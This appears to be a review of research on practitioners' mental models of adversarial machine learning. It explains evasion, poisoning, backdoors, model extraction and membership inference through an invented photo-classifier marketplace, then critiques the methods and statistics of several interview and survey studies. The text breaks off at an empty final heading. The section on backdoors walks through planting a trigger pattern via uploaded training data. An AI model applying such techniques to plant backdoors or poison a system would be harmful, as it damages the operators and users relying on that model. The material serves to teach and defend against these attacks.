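# Mental models of adversarial machine learning among industry practitioners

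## Attacks on machine learning, and what a mental model is

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models through their training data, inputs or outputs, and of defences against them. It began in the mid-2000s with attacks on spam filters and on detectors of computer worms. Around 2013 researchers showed that neural networks for image recognition had the same kind of weakness, and the number of papers then grew rapidly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to mid-2024.

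Most of the people who put models into products did not write any of those papers. These practitioners are data scientists, engineers and technical leads, and whether a company defends its model depends a good deal on what they think an attack is. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems. The participants often did not distinguish attacks on machine learning from conventional IT security, meaning protection that does not depend on how a model learns, such as passwords, encryption, access control and patched libraries.

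### A company that checks photographs

Suppose a small company runs an online marketplace for second-hand goods. Sellers upload photographs of their items, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each photograph for banned goods such as knives. The example is invented but plausible, since a computer vision practitioner whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described a community feature that lets users upload images.

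A pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting data through training and testing to running the model in a product. The company's pipeline starts with photographs from past listings. The company labels a photograph "allowed" if it went online and drew no complaint, and "banned" if the classifier blocked it or another user reported it. Staff check a few by hand. Once a month the company trains a new classifier on the collection, tests it on photographs held back from training, and puts it on a server behind a programming interface (API). Anyone with an account can send a photograph to the API, which returns a label and a confidence, such as "banned, 0.97". The photograph then joins the collection for next month's training.

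### Five attacks on it

Evasion means changing an input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. For example, a seller alters one photograph of a knife until the API returns "allowed", though any buyer can still see the knife, and the banned listing goes online. Researchers usually treat this as an optimisation problem. If x is the photograph, f(x) the label that the classifier returns and δ the change to the pixels, the attacker looks for the smallest δ such that f(x + δ) = "allowed". An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate in which direction to change each pixel. An attacker without it sends variants and observes how the model's confidence changes, and Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

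Real evasion tends to be cruder than that. The same taxonomy describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimising anything.

In poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data or labels so that the trained model performs badly or as the attacker wishes. Here the attacker controls a share of the data collected next month. A rival marketplace could open a few hundred accounts and repeatedly report saucepans as banned goods. The saucepans would be mislabeled, the next classifier would block cookware, and honest sellers would leave. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field's first decade, describes the aim of such attacks as maximizing the model's error on new data.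 Damage on that scale shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, and causing it by flipping labels may require changing a large fraction of the data. An attacker who wants only one kind of folding knife to pass can change far less data and leave the overall figures nearly untouched.

In "clean-label" poisoning, attackers supply the examples but don't control the labels. For example, people can submit files to a malware-scanning service, where antivirus software labels them. Preventing users from labelling data therefore makes poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out.

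Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. They document only a few cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016; spammers who sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter; and a batch of doctored ransomware samples that led the VirusTotal scanning service to misclassify that family of ransomware. In all of them the system kept learning from whatever the public sent it, as the photograph company's system does every month.

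A backdoor is a hidden pattern learned in training that makes the model give a chosen output whenever the pattern appears. (In conventional IT security the word means a hidden way into software, which causes some confusion later on.) The attacker needs control over both training data and the later input. Suppose a dealer posts several hundred pictures of knives, each with a small yellow star in the corner and blurred or angled just enough to get past the current classifier, and takes the listings down before anybody complains. The pictures all enter the training data as "allowed". If there are enough of them, the next classifier learns to associate the star with "allowed". The dealer can then post a sharp picture of any knife, add the star, and have it approved. Knives without a star still get blocked, and the company's test photographs contain no stars, so testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

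In model extraction, also called model stealing, the attacker controls only their own queries and leaves the pipeline unchanged. They send the API many photographs, record the answers and train a substitute model on them. The practitioner with the community feature understood this clearly, despite reporting no training in security: "Somebody could send us 100.000 images and collect all the results". The company loses the exclusive use of something it paid to build. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that exact extraction is impossible, so the attacker ends up with a different model that does the job about as well, which is often enough. The attacker can also practise evasion on the substitute and send only the finished picture to the real API.

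The last of the five, membership inference, means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker needs a copy of the record and access to the API. For example, an insurer might have a client's photograph of a watch reported stolen and wonder whether the client had in fact sold it on the marketplace. Models tend to do better on examples they were trained on, so one widely used attack computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on the photograph. If the loss falls below a threshold, usually the average loss over training examples, the attacker concludes that the photograph was in the training data. For a classifier like this one, the loss is commonly −ln(p), where p is the confidence in the correct label. With a threshold of 0.05, the insurer would infer that the watch was once for sale if the confidence were 0.99, which gives a loss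 of 0.01, and that it was not if the confidence were 0.80, which gives a loss of 0.22. Both inferences can be wrong, and an outsider has to estimate the threshold.

The leak reveals that a person's data is in the dataset. This rarely matters when the data is about second-hand goods, but it does when membership itself is secret, as in the standard example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease.

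### What an ordinary account is enough for

All of these attacks went through the upload button, the report button and the API, and nobody guessed a password or broke into a server. Researchers call these black-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and works through the interfaces open to normal users. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks the most practical for that reason. Biggio and Roli sort attacks by whether the attacker controls test data or training data. At the photograph company, a single upload gives control of both, because it is test data on the day it arrives and training data a month later.

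In a break-in, by contrast, someone finds an administrator's password in a leaked list, logs in to the server and copies the file that holds the model. The company loses its model, as in extraction, but more thoroughly, because the thief has the original. The theft doesn't depend on how the model learns, and the same login would also give access to the payroll. A better password would prevent the break-in, and a second login factor might too, but neither would stop a customer who sends 100,000 photographs from a valid account. For that, the company can cap queries or watch for odd patterns of use, though NIST's taxonomy recommends using these measures with caution because determined attackers get around them.

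The defences also differ in kind. Much of modern cryptography has been proved secure under stated conditions. The machine learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs, so most defences are used because they have seemed to work, and better attacks have since broken a number of published ones. NIST's taxonomy therefore leaves attacks on the computers that run a model to the older cybersecurity taxonomies.

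Conventional security and adversarial machine learning overlap somewhat. Someone who steals the model file can calculate an evasion exactly instead of probing for one. Access controls on the photograph collection stop an outsider from editing it directly. And some adversarial machine learning attacks, such as tampering with the training code, require much more access than a user account gives. So it is reasonable for a practitioner to bring up passwords when discussing poisoning, but a problem if they think of nothing else.

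Since these attacks became standard examples, the field has grown to include generative AI. The typical attack there is prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads contains an attacker's instructions. A classifier is still a fair example. As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that predictive systems of this sort made up most industrial applications.

### Mental models

A mental model is a person's lasting, simplified inner picture of how a system works, which they use to reason about it. The idea comes from cognitive science, particularly from two 1980s books titled *Mental Models*. In one, Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by imagining the situation a set of statements describes and seeing what else is true in it, rather than by applying rules of logic. The other, a collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, looked at how people understand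 particular things, such as electric circuits, where some people picture current as water running through pipes.

The water picture leaves out nearly everything a physicist knows about electricity, but a person who holds it can still correctly answer many practical questions, such as what happens to the current with a stronger battery, and act on the answers. An incomplete model is useful for this reason, and because it works, its owner may never notice the gaps. An engineer at the photograph company who thinks of attackers as people who get into servers will rightly patch the server and change the passwords, but her model gives her no reason to look through last month's uploads for yellow stars. Opaque systems make this problem worse. Bieringer and colleagues note that people who deal with a process they cannot see into try to reduce its complexity, and can end up with a picture that is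 too simple or wrong.

Security research divides mental models into structural and functional components. The structural components are the parts a person believes a system has, and the functional components are the ways the person believes those parts affect each other. Bieringer and colleagues take the distinction from Wu and Zappala (2018), *When is a Tree Really a Truck?*, a study of how people picture encryption. At the photograph company, the structural components are uploads, labels, training, the classifier and the API. One functional component is that a seller's upload today changes what the classifier does next month. Someone who knows all the parts but misses that connection will understand evasion well enough but find poisoning by a customer hard to imagine. Such gaps are also a reason to have people draw the system, because a missing arrow is easier to spot in a sketch than in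 a conversation.

Wu and Zappala studied mental models of encryption because people who had to take an active part in using encryption tools struggled and made mistakes. Some of the obstacles they found were social rather than technical. Their participants associated the personal use of encryption with illicit activity or paranoia, which better menus would not fix. Conference slides from 2020, *Improving Mental Models Of End To End Encrypted Communications*, draw on this and other work to describe opposite mistakes, with some people believing that encryption protects against anything and others that anyone who works in IT can break it.

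The closest precedent for the work on machine learning is a 2019 study of HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. In *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA*, Krombholz, Busse and colleagues interviewed 18 end users and 12 system administrators. Participants thought aloud while drawing what happens when someone sends an encrypted message, shops online or uses online banking. The researchers chose drawings because much of what people know about technology guides their decisions but is hard to put into words.

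Eleven of the 18 end users drew a central encryption service, a kind of HTTPS relay station that does not exist. Many mistook encryption for authentication, or proof of who somebody is. The study's title quotes one of them, who supposed that banks ask for a second login code (2FA) to make up for weak encryption. Another thought the browser's lock symbol was a login prompt and clicked around to make it go away. One end user with no deeper understanding of keys or certificates still correctly expected the connection to be equally secure whether he was buying "a pen or a house".

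The administrators did better, but had different gaps in their understanding. Most could recite the messages that a browser and server exchange, but most could not explain how HTTPS works underneath. Several described encryption and the check on the server's identity as unrelated, although a secure connection needs both. A 2020 poster by Krombholz and colleagues states that wrong mental models lead end users to mistrust HTTPS and administrators to configure it incorrectly. The interviews alone cannot establish the claim about administrators, because a drawing of a protocol does not show how someone set up a server. But the claim fits earlier studies in which administrators did get the setup wrong. The poster recommends encryption by default and setup tools that make the link between certificates and encryption clear.

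A practitioner who trains and runs a classifier is in the same position as those administrators, making choices that affect everyone who uses the product. Krombholz later co-authored the 2022 study of machine learning practitioners, whose interviews with drawing tasks follow the HTTPS study and the work on encryption.

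## How the studies drew out what practitioners think

Besides the study by Bieringer and colleagues, five others, published between 2020 and 2026, used interviews or online surveys to ask practitioners about attacks on machine learning. They chose different participants and asked their questions in a different order, and both choices affect what the answers mean.

### Fifteen interviews and a whiteboard

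Recruiting was difficult because multinational companies showed interest in the study and then declined after internal risk assessments. The researchers turned to smaller firms, where they could write directly to decision-makers. They recruited through their own contacts, LinkedIn, and databases such as Crunchbase, where they looked for European AI companies that had raised more than a million dollars.

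All 15 participants worked in organisations with fewer than 200 employees, nine of them in companies with fewer than 50. Eight held managing positions, three were software or machine learning engineers, three were researchers, and one person's role was unknown, according to *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 workshop paper by Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues on the same interviews. Four participants worked in cybersecurity, and the others' fields included healthcare and human resources. The researchers required a background in machine learning or computer science but no knowledge of security.

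Participants answered eight multiple-choice questions, modelled on job interviews, that tested their general knowledge of machine learning. They got 6.64 right on average, compared with the 2.66 expected from guessing. A weak grasp of machine learning in general is therefore unlikely to explain why a participant misunderstood an attack.

The interviews took about 40 minutes on average and had three parts. In the first, participants described a project they were working on, its goal and who else was involved. In the second, they drew the project's pipeline on a shared digital whiteboard and said which part was crucial to the business. The interviewers told them there was no wrong way to draw it. In the third, participants said whether they regularly dealt with security and what problems they had met. They also described where in the pipeline a problem began, how it developed, what they did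 to prevent it, and what an attacker would want. Asking where a problem begins brings out the structural components of a mental model, and asking how it develops brings out the functional ones.

The interviewers showed participants a sheet of attacks only after they had made a drawing. Participants read the sheet, said whether each attack was relevant to their own project and, if it was, added it to the drawing in a different colour. One participant's drawing has red marks made before seeing the sheet and blue marks made after.

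The sheet in the paper's appendix covers evasion, poisoning (including backdoors) and membership inference, each with a short example. In the poisoning example, a classifier of cats and dogs labels every image containing a smiley as a cat. The sheet does not include model extraction, but one participant's drawing has purple marks for "reverse engineering", and according to the caption, the participant added the colours after seeing the attacks. Perhaps the interviewers described more attacks than the sheet contains, or perhaps the participant thought of reverse engineering alone, so it is hard to know which answers about extraction the researchers had prompted.

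The researchers waited until after the interview to have participants rate how familiar they had been with a list of attacks, so that the list couldn't influence the conversation. They included two obscure terms, "adversarial initialization" and "neural trojans", to catch people who claimed to know every attack.

### Before and after the attacks are named

Participants give unprompted answers before the researcher names or describes specific attacks, and prompted answers afterwards. If an interviewer asks the engineer at the photograph company about security and she talks about passwords, we learn what comes to her mind first, but she may still have heard of poisoning. If the interviewer then describes a backdoor and she agrees that a dealer could plant one with yellow stars, we learn that she can follow a description and apply it to her own system, but not whether she would have thought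 of it herself. Nobody describes attacks to her on an ordinary working day, so her unprompted answer is probably the better guide to what she will defend against.

The interviews by Bieringer and colleagues gave participants some prompting even before the sheet. The opening script thanked them for their perspective on "security in machine learning" and said the last part of the interview would be about it. Some participants still mentioned no attack on machine learning until the interviewers asked, which is stronger evidence that such attacks weren't on their minds than it would have been without the script. Others did mention attacks before being asked, but the script may have prompted them.

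Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, took more care not to prompt participants to think about security. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for 80 minutes on average and left security and privacy out of the recruitment material. They began with participants' education, learning habits and current projects, and waited to see whether anyone would raise security on their own. They then asked about security in general, and after that about adversarial machine learning. Before defining the term, they asked whether participants knew of it and could explain it. The explanations showed that some participants had confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images and other data. These participants would have been counted as informed in a survey that asked only whether they had heard of adversarial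 machine learning.

A survey can also separate the two kinds of answer if it asks an open question first. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work before mentioning any attack. Later they described poisoning, backdoors, evasion, membership inference and model stealing in about two sentences each, without naming them, and asked how relevant each was and why. Leaving out the names avoids at least one misunderstanding, since a participant in the earlier interviews had read "backdoor" in its conventional sense. The survey also included a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Some participants reported high concern about it, but participants as a group rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so most were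 not simply agreeing with whatever sounded dangerous.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, used free answers mainly in a pilot study. They had 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students describe in their own words the threats and defences they knew, and built the main questionnaire from the replies. It named and briefly explained four attacks: poisoning, evasion, inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and impersonation (getting a model to take the attacker for somebody else). Participants were asked whether they knew each attack and had done anything to prevent it, so the main survey measures recognition. The explanations were meant for people who knew an attack but not its name, though they may also have led a few participants to report knowing an attack they had only just read about.

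Two studies are less informative about what practitioners think of unprompted. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, went through a list of 11 attacks with people at 28 organisations and asked them to choose the one that would affect their organisation most. Since each could choose only one, an attack that everybody considered the second worst would have scored zero. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, gave 12 professionals a ten-minute online survey of open and closed questions, starting with their background in security, privacy and machine learning. Listing their security courses may make respondents readier to express concern about security a few questions later.

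### Who took part

Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each organisation, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten were in cybersecurity, and none was a start-up. By contrast, Bieringer and colleagues studied small companies remotely. If the same misunderstanding appears in both studies, company size is unlikely to explain it.

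Pay and advertising also affect who takes part. Boenisch and colleagues advertised on social media and in groups on Reddit and LinkedIn, paid nothing, and told visitors that the survey was about security and privacy awareness. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 finished the survey, and the researchers kept 83 after removing students. They acknowledged that the survey might have attracted people who already cared about the subject, in which case awareness in 2020 was lower than they measured.

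Something similar may have happened to Grosse and colleagues, who recruited through direct messages in online machine learning communities. Nine people declined the questionnaire after looking at it because they felt they knew too little, had no exposure to the topic or didn't consider it relevant to their area. People like them are the most important to include in such a survey. The paper also presents its sample as industrial practitioners, although 35 of the 139 respondents were academics without industry experience.

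Mink and colleagues avoided much of this by recruiting on the freelancing platform Upwork, where they offered $89 for a 90-minute interview without revealing the topic. Their participants came from five continents but were all between 23 and 37 years old, and people who look for work on Upwork may differ from other practitioners. Kakkad and colleagues recruited with posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and on a message board for their university's alumni. They chose 12 people from 24 inquiries, and nine of the 12 had worked in security, so the sample does not represent ordinary model builders.

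| Study | Who answered | Method | How the attacks came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (2020) | 28 organisations, mostly large | Interviews with a developer and a security specialist | Participants chose one from a list of 11 |
| Boenisch and colleagues (2021) | 83 people, mostly in Europe | Online survey, 11 minutes on average | By name, with explanations |
| Bieringer and colleagues (2022) | 15 people at small European firms | Interviews with drawing, 40 minutes on average | Open questions on security, then a sheet of attacks |
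| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | 139 people in at least 26 countries | Online survey of 32 questions | Open question, then descriptions without names |
| Mink and colleagues (2023) | 21 people from Upwork | Interviews, 80 minutes on average | Projects, general security, the term itself, then a definition |
| Kakkad and colleagues (2026) | 12 people, most with security experience | Online survey, 10 minutes | Questions on background, then open and closed questions on security |

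### From transcripts to codes

Researchers have to decide how to classify what participants say and draw in an interview. They do this with codes, which are labels they attach to a passage or to part of a drawing. Bieringer and colleagues used many codes, including "poisoning", "access control" and "doubting attacker".

Two researchers first went through the drawings and, sentence by sentence, the transcripts, each making up labels, or codes, along the way. The team compared the results, added codes for passages in which a participant mixed up adversarial machine learning and conventional security, and coded everything again. They then sorted the codes into groups and proposed candidate mental models, each with a definition, the codes behind it, and quotations and drawings as examples. The finished scheme had 77 codes in 12 groups for the interviews and 44 codes in five groups for the drawings.

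If two people code the same material separately, one can measure how far they agree. A plain percentage is misleading because coders who use a label rarely will agree most of the time just by not using it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Suppose two coders read 100 statements and decide whether each is about poisoning. Both say yes to 10 and no to 80. They disagree on the other 10, and each coder says yes to 15 in total. Then p_o = 0.90. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.15 × 0.15 and no with probability 0.85 × 0.85, so p_e = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. By a common convention, agreement is "substantial" from a kappa of about 0.61 upwards, and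 a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement.

Bieringer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the drawings. The coders agreed on 989 transcript codes and disagreed on 136, which is 88% agreement. The drawings had 275 codes with 42 disagreements, or about 85% agreement. It is odd that the drawings have the lower percentage but the much higher kappa. If the kappas come from these counts, chance agreement must have been about 58% for the transcripts and close to zero for the drawings. Both kappas are respectable, but the gap between them is no reason to think that drawings are easier to interpret than speech. The researchers had to hold all the interviews remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they note that the limits of the digital whiteboard may have affected the sketches.

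Kappa also measures only consistency, so it will still be high if both coders share a wrong idea of what a participant meant. The two lead authors held the interviews themselves and then worked out the categories. The team kept refining the codes until agreement was good, so a decent kappa was partly a condition for stopping. Readers can use the long quotations in the paper to check whether a participant really was confused.

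Grosse and colleagues coded people's written reasons for considering an attack relevant or irrelevant, with kappas between 0.53 and 0.79. The two lowest, 0.53 and 0.55, are for the reasons for dismissing membership inference and model stealing. The authors describe their agreement as substantial, but both values are below 0.61, the usual threshold for that label. However, they count only the codes on which both coders agreed, which makes their totals cautious. Four of the survey's five authors had also written the interview study, so the survey isn't a fully independent check on the interviews.

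Mink and colleagues chose not to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between coders. Two coders worked on each transcript and met to settle their differences, which turned out to be remarks that one of them had missed. The researchers argue that they wanted to find out which obstacles exist, not how common they are, and that pursuing a high kappa can push coders towards cruder labels. This is reasonable, but it means that "several participants" in their paper should not be turned into a percentage.

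In the pilot by Boenisch and colleagues, the coders' agreement on short written answers reached a kappa of 0.93. For the main survey, the researchers combined participants' familiarity with attacks and defences into an awareness score using factor analysis, which looks for a common quantity behind many related answers. They kept the 13 of 18 items that were closely enough related to that quantity. The score runs from 0 for the least aware participant to 1 for the most aware, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that someone knows 40% of the attacks and defences, and scores can't be compared with those from another sample.

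### Changed themes and figures that don't add up

The main themes of the interview study changed between its two published versions. In the 2021 workshop paper, Bieringer and colleagues found four "characteristic ranges" in practitioners' mental models: how they separate machine learning security from conventional security, the structural and functional components, differences between individuals, and technical depth. The 2022 paper has two "facets". The first is again the blurred line between the two kinds of security. The second, which was not a separate range in 2021, is that practitioners think of whole workflows where researchers think of single models. The authors moved the structural and functional components to an appendix and left differences between individuals largely to future work.

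Regrouping is normal in this kind of analysis, but the first facet appeared both before and after it, while the second resulted from it. This is a reason to be somewhat more confident in the first. At least one count also changed, from all 15 participants mentioning a conventional security defence in the 2021 version to 13 in the 2022 version, although both versions report the same kappas.

Some of Kumar and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. They let each of 28 organisations choose one top attack, but their table shows 29 choices, and their table of sectors shows 29 organisations. They state in the introduction that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, but in the findings they give the figure as 22 of 25, excluding three government organisations that had given no satisfactory answer. The second figure is safer to use.

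Kakkad and colleagues describe the study by Boenisch and colleagues as interviews with 72 people, but it was a survey of 83. They also report that about 95% of their own 12 participants had worked with machine learning algorithms, which is impossible, since 11 of 12 is 92% and 12 of 12 is 100%. They ran six significance tests on these 12 people and report no correction for multiple tests, which raises the chance that at least one result is a fluke.

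### What fifteen people can show

Five of the 15 participants interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues did not mention adversarial machine learning until the interviewers asked about it. It is tempting to conclude that this is true of a third of practitioners. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the uncertainty would be large. One standard formula for a 95% interval, Wilson's, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

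where p is the observed share, n the number of people and z = 1.96. With p = 5/15 and n = 15, the interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The true share could be one in six or more than half. With the same share in a random sample of 139, it would run from about 26% to 41%.

Neither sample was random, and the formula doesn't account for the multinationals that declined or the people who closed the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little. The direction of the error is also not always clear. People who agree to talk about security may know more about it than their colleagues, while managers, who made up half of the 2022 sample, may know less about technical details than the engineers who report to them.

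Small samples are better for finding out which views exist than for measuring how common they are. If one practitioner in five holds a view and would express it in an interview, the chance of hearing it at least once from 15 randomly chosen people is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. For a view that one in ten holds, the chance is still 79%. Bieringer and colleagues stopped at 15 interviews, and Mink and colleagues at 21, because they had reached saturation, when further interviews bring up no new themes. But saturation applies only to the kind of people a study includes. A view that is common at large carmakers could easily be missing from 15 interviews at small firms.

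## Where practitioners mix machine learning security with IT security

In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Bieringer and colleagues write that practitioners "often confuse" machine learning security with threats and defences that aren't directly related to machine learning. They support this with quotations from six participants and a count of which topics came up together. The quotations show fairly precisely where some participants' reasoning goes wrong. The count is harder to interpret, and it supports a weaker claim than the one in the abstract.

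### Four remarks

An attack on a model needs a way in, an action by the attacker, and a result. In four of the quotations, a participant starts by describing an attack on machine learning but replaces at least one of these parts with something from conventional IT security.

P20, who worked in healthcare, said evasion "would require someone to exactly know how we deploy", as well as where the company deploys the model "and which keys we use". P20 imagines an attacker who has to find and gain access to the system where the model runs. To evade a model, however, an attacker has to get an altered input to it, and anyone whose inputs the model normally accepts can do that. Knowing how a company deploys its model would make evasion easier, but it isn't necessary.

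It isn't clear what P20 meant by keys. In the 2021 workshop paper, Bieringer and colleagues took them to be cryptographic keys, and in 2022 they added access tokens as a possibility. Such a token often only shows that a customer has an account, and the customer's software sends it with each request. If P20 meant tokens, P20 was right about strangers and overlooked only customers, who already have them.

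P18, who worked at the same company, went further and said membership inference "could be only if you break in", log in to the company's computer "and then do some data manipulation". The attack doesn't require logging in or changing any data, and changing the data wouldn't reveal whose records are in it.

P18 knew that the system had an API, and said at another point that "the countermeasures are all in the API". So the API was a structural component of P18's mental model, but P18 didn't make the functional connection between the answers the API returns and the training data behind them.

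Thinking aloud about poisoning, P11, who worked in business intelligence, said "the only way to install a backdoor into our models" would be for the company to use Python modules (packages of ready-made code) that are "somewhat wicked or have a backdoor". In machine learning poisoning, a backdoor is a pattern the model learns from tampered training data, but P11 described a hidden way into a program through tampered software. In P11's drawing, the word "backdoor" points to the Python modules.

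The researchers are partly to blame for P11's confusion. They wrote on the participants' sheet of attacks that a poisoning attacker may want "to install a backdoor", and people usually use "install" for software. The sheet's example about cats and smileys should have made the meaning clear, but P11 seems to have been more influenced by the word "install".

P12, who worked in retail, said of poisoning that "you would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure". As with P20, this changes how the attacker gets in, since a poisoner can simply be a user whose data the company collects and trains on. Google's defences don't stop that user, because the company itself brings the data past them. In 2021 the authors called the infrastructure irrelevant to the attack, which was too strong, because an intruder who reached the cloud storage could edit the training data directly. In 2022 they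 wrote instead that the attack arrives in data the user uploads, while the participant sees the infrastructure as an obstacle.

P20, P18 and P12 all picture an intruder, although the attack needs only a user. Neither they nor P11 reported any course or private study in security, though P12 reported completing a course on adversarial machine learning. The four had worked in their profession for one to one and a half years, compared with an average of six in the sample. They therefore probably think of IT security in everyday terms, as logins, keys and suspicious downloads. But these remarks were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show whether newcomers make the mistake more often than others.

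### Which topics came up together

Two other participants talked about theft without saying how it would happen. P6 worried about the company's models and training data and said that "if people steal that would be bad". P9 said the company could have put its models on Android phones, "but we don't want anybody to steal our models". Bieringer and colleagues wondered from such remarks whether participants cared mainly about what they might lose and much less about how.

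To see where participants mixed machine learning security with IT security, the researchers compared pairs of codes, one from each field, that describe a similar loss. Their code "code breach" covers the loss of a model or its software by conventional means. It appeared six times with "model stealing" and once without it. Three participants mentioned membership inference and eleven mentioned a data breach, and the two codes overlapped twice. Attacks on availability, which stop a system from working, came up twice as a machine learning threat and four times as a conventional one, but the two codes appeared together only once.

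The authors don't compare these overlaps with chance. Suppose one code appears in a of n interviews and the other in b of them. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of interviews with both is ab/n, and the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = C(b, k) · C(n − b, a − k) / C(n, a)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. For theft, a = 6, b = 7 and n = 15. The expected overlap is 42/15 = 2.8, and the probability of the full six is 7/5005, or about 0.1%. The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

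| Machine learning code | Conventional code | Together | Expected by chance | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing (6) | Code breach (7) | 6 | 2.8 | 0.1% |
| Membership inference (3) | Data breach (11) | 2 | 2.2 | 85% |
| Attack on availability (2) | Attack on availability (4) | 1 | 0.5 | 48% |

This assumes that every number is a count of interviews. The authors say so only for membership inference and data breach. For the other codes they write "times", and the total of six for model stealing is inferred from their wording. If "times" means passages of text, six overlaps would be even less likely to arise by chance, because the transcripts contain far more than 15 passages. But the overlaps would also mean less, because a coder who can't tell which kind of theft a speaker means by "steal our models" may well attach both labels to the same sentence.

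Either way, the two kinds of theft clearly tend to come up in the same interviews, but that doesn't mean participants confuse them. P9 is a counterexample. P9's remark about phones concerns somebody copying a file, which is conventional theft, while P9's remark about 100,000 images correctly describes extraction. A person would get both codes whether they understood both routes or couldn't tell them apart.

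The sheet of attacks may also have contributed. It had no entry for extraction, so participants had only the everyday word "steal", which can mean either copying a model's file or copying its behaviour. Membership inference, by contrast, has no everyday name, and the description participants read mentioned the model's confidence.

For privacy, the test could show almost nothing, because 11 of the 15 participants mentioned a data breach and only three mentioned membership inference. Even if all three had also mentioned a data breach, an overlap that large would occur by chance 36% of the time. The small overlap is therefore no evidence that participants distinguish the two. Nine people mentioned a data breach but not membership inference. They may have seen the difference and not thought membership inference worth discussing, or they may have known of only one way data could leak.

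From these counts, Bieringer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of security are not interchangeable in their participants' mental models. The conclusion is probably right, but a better argument for it than the counts is that participants took conventional threats for granted and tended to doubt attacks on machine learning. They could hardly have done so if they had seen no difference between the two.

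The abstract's claim that practitioners "often confuse" the two kinds of security is more doubtful. The researchers coded passages in which a participant confuses them, but they don't report how many passages or people received that code. Readers have only the printed examples, and the four clear ones come from three companies. The more careful wording in the paper's conclusion is preferable. It says that participants "often mingled" the topics without using them interchangeably, and Mink and colleagues summarise the finding in much the same way.

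### What people name when asked about security

The survey of 139 people offers a larger set of answers, though shorter ones. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Why do so?*, a short paper on that survey, sorted the replies to its opening question into these groups:

| Type of concern | Codes |
|---|---|
| Data | 52 |
| Security unrelated to machine learning attacks | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
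| Organisational matters | 20 |
| Privacy | 16 |
| Machine learning in general | 10 |

These are counts of codes, not people, because one reply could receive several codes. Conventional security, such as "user access control" and flaws in open-source libraries, still came up more often than attacks on machine learning. The researchers find this notable because they had "explicitly asked for ML security".

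The questionnaire answers don't quite show that practitioners confuse machine learning security with IT security. The question was about the most pressing security challenges "in your daily work and your organization's AI workflows, products or systems". An AI product runs on servers, has user accounts and depends on libraries, so "user access control" is a correct answer. One respondent clearly distinguished the two kinds of threat, writing that traditional attacks apply to AI as well and still seem to be the most prevalent, while evasion and poisoning are less so.

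The welcome text gave respondents a hint by mentioning "altered data to force wrong classification outputs" and manipulated data that changes trained models. Without it, there might have been fewer than the 21 codes for attacks on machine learning. The 35 codes for other security are a fair sign of what these practitioners considered urgent, but they don't show that anybody was confused.

A later answer in the same survey does look like confusion. One respondent dismissed evasion because multifactor login, role-based access, monitoring and encryption left an attacker little opportunity to alter data. Like P20, this respondent assumes that an attacker must gain access to the system before changing an input, but the attacker could submit an input that is already altered.

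Data, the largest category, is also the hardest to interpret. At least 28 of its codes were for replies as vague as "data leak" or "data security". A person who writes "data security" may be thinking of a stolen database, customers' privacy or poisoned training examples. Grosse and colleagues note that nearly all attacks on machine learning can be seen as attacks through data, and they leave the interpretation of these answers to future work. If even half of the vague replies were about poisoning, attacks on machine learning would have been as common in the answers as conventional security, but it is just as possible that none were.

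P11's misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been common in this survey, where the word "backdoor" came only at the end of the description. Respondents who considered this attack irrelevant mostly doubted that an attacker would have a motive or said that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. The common reasons reported don't include malicious software libraries.

### Separate fields

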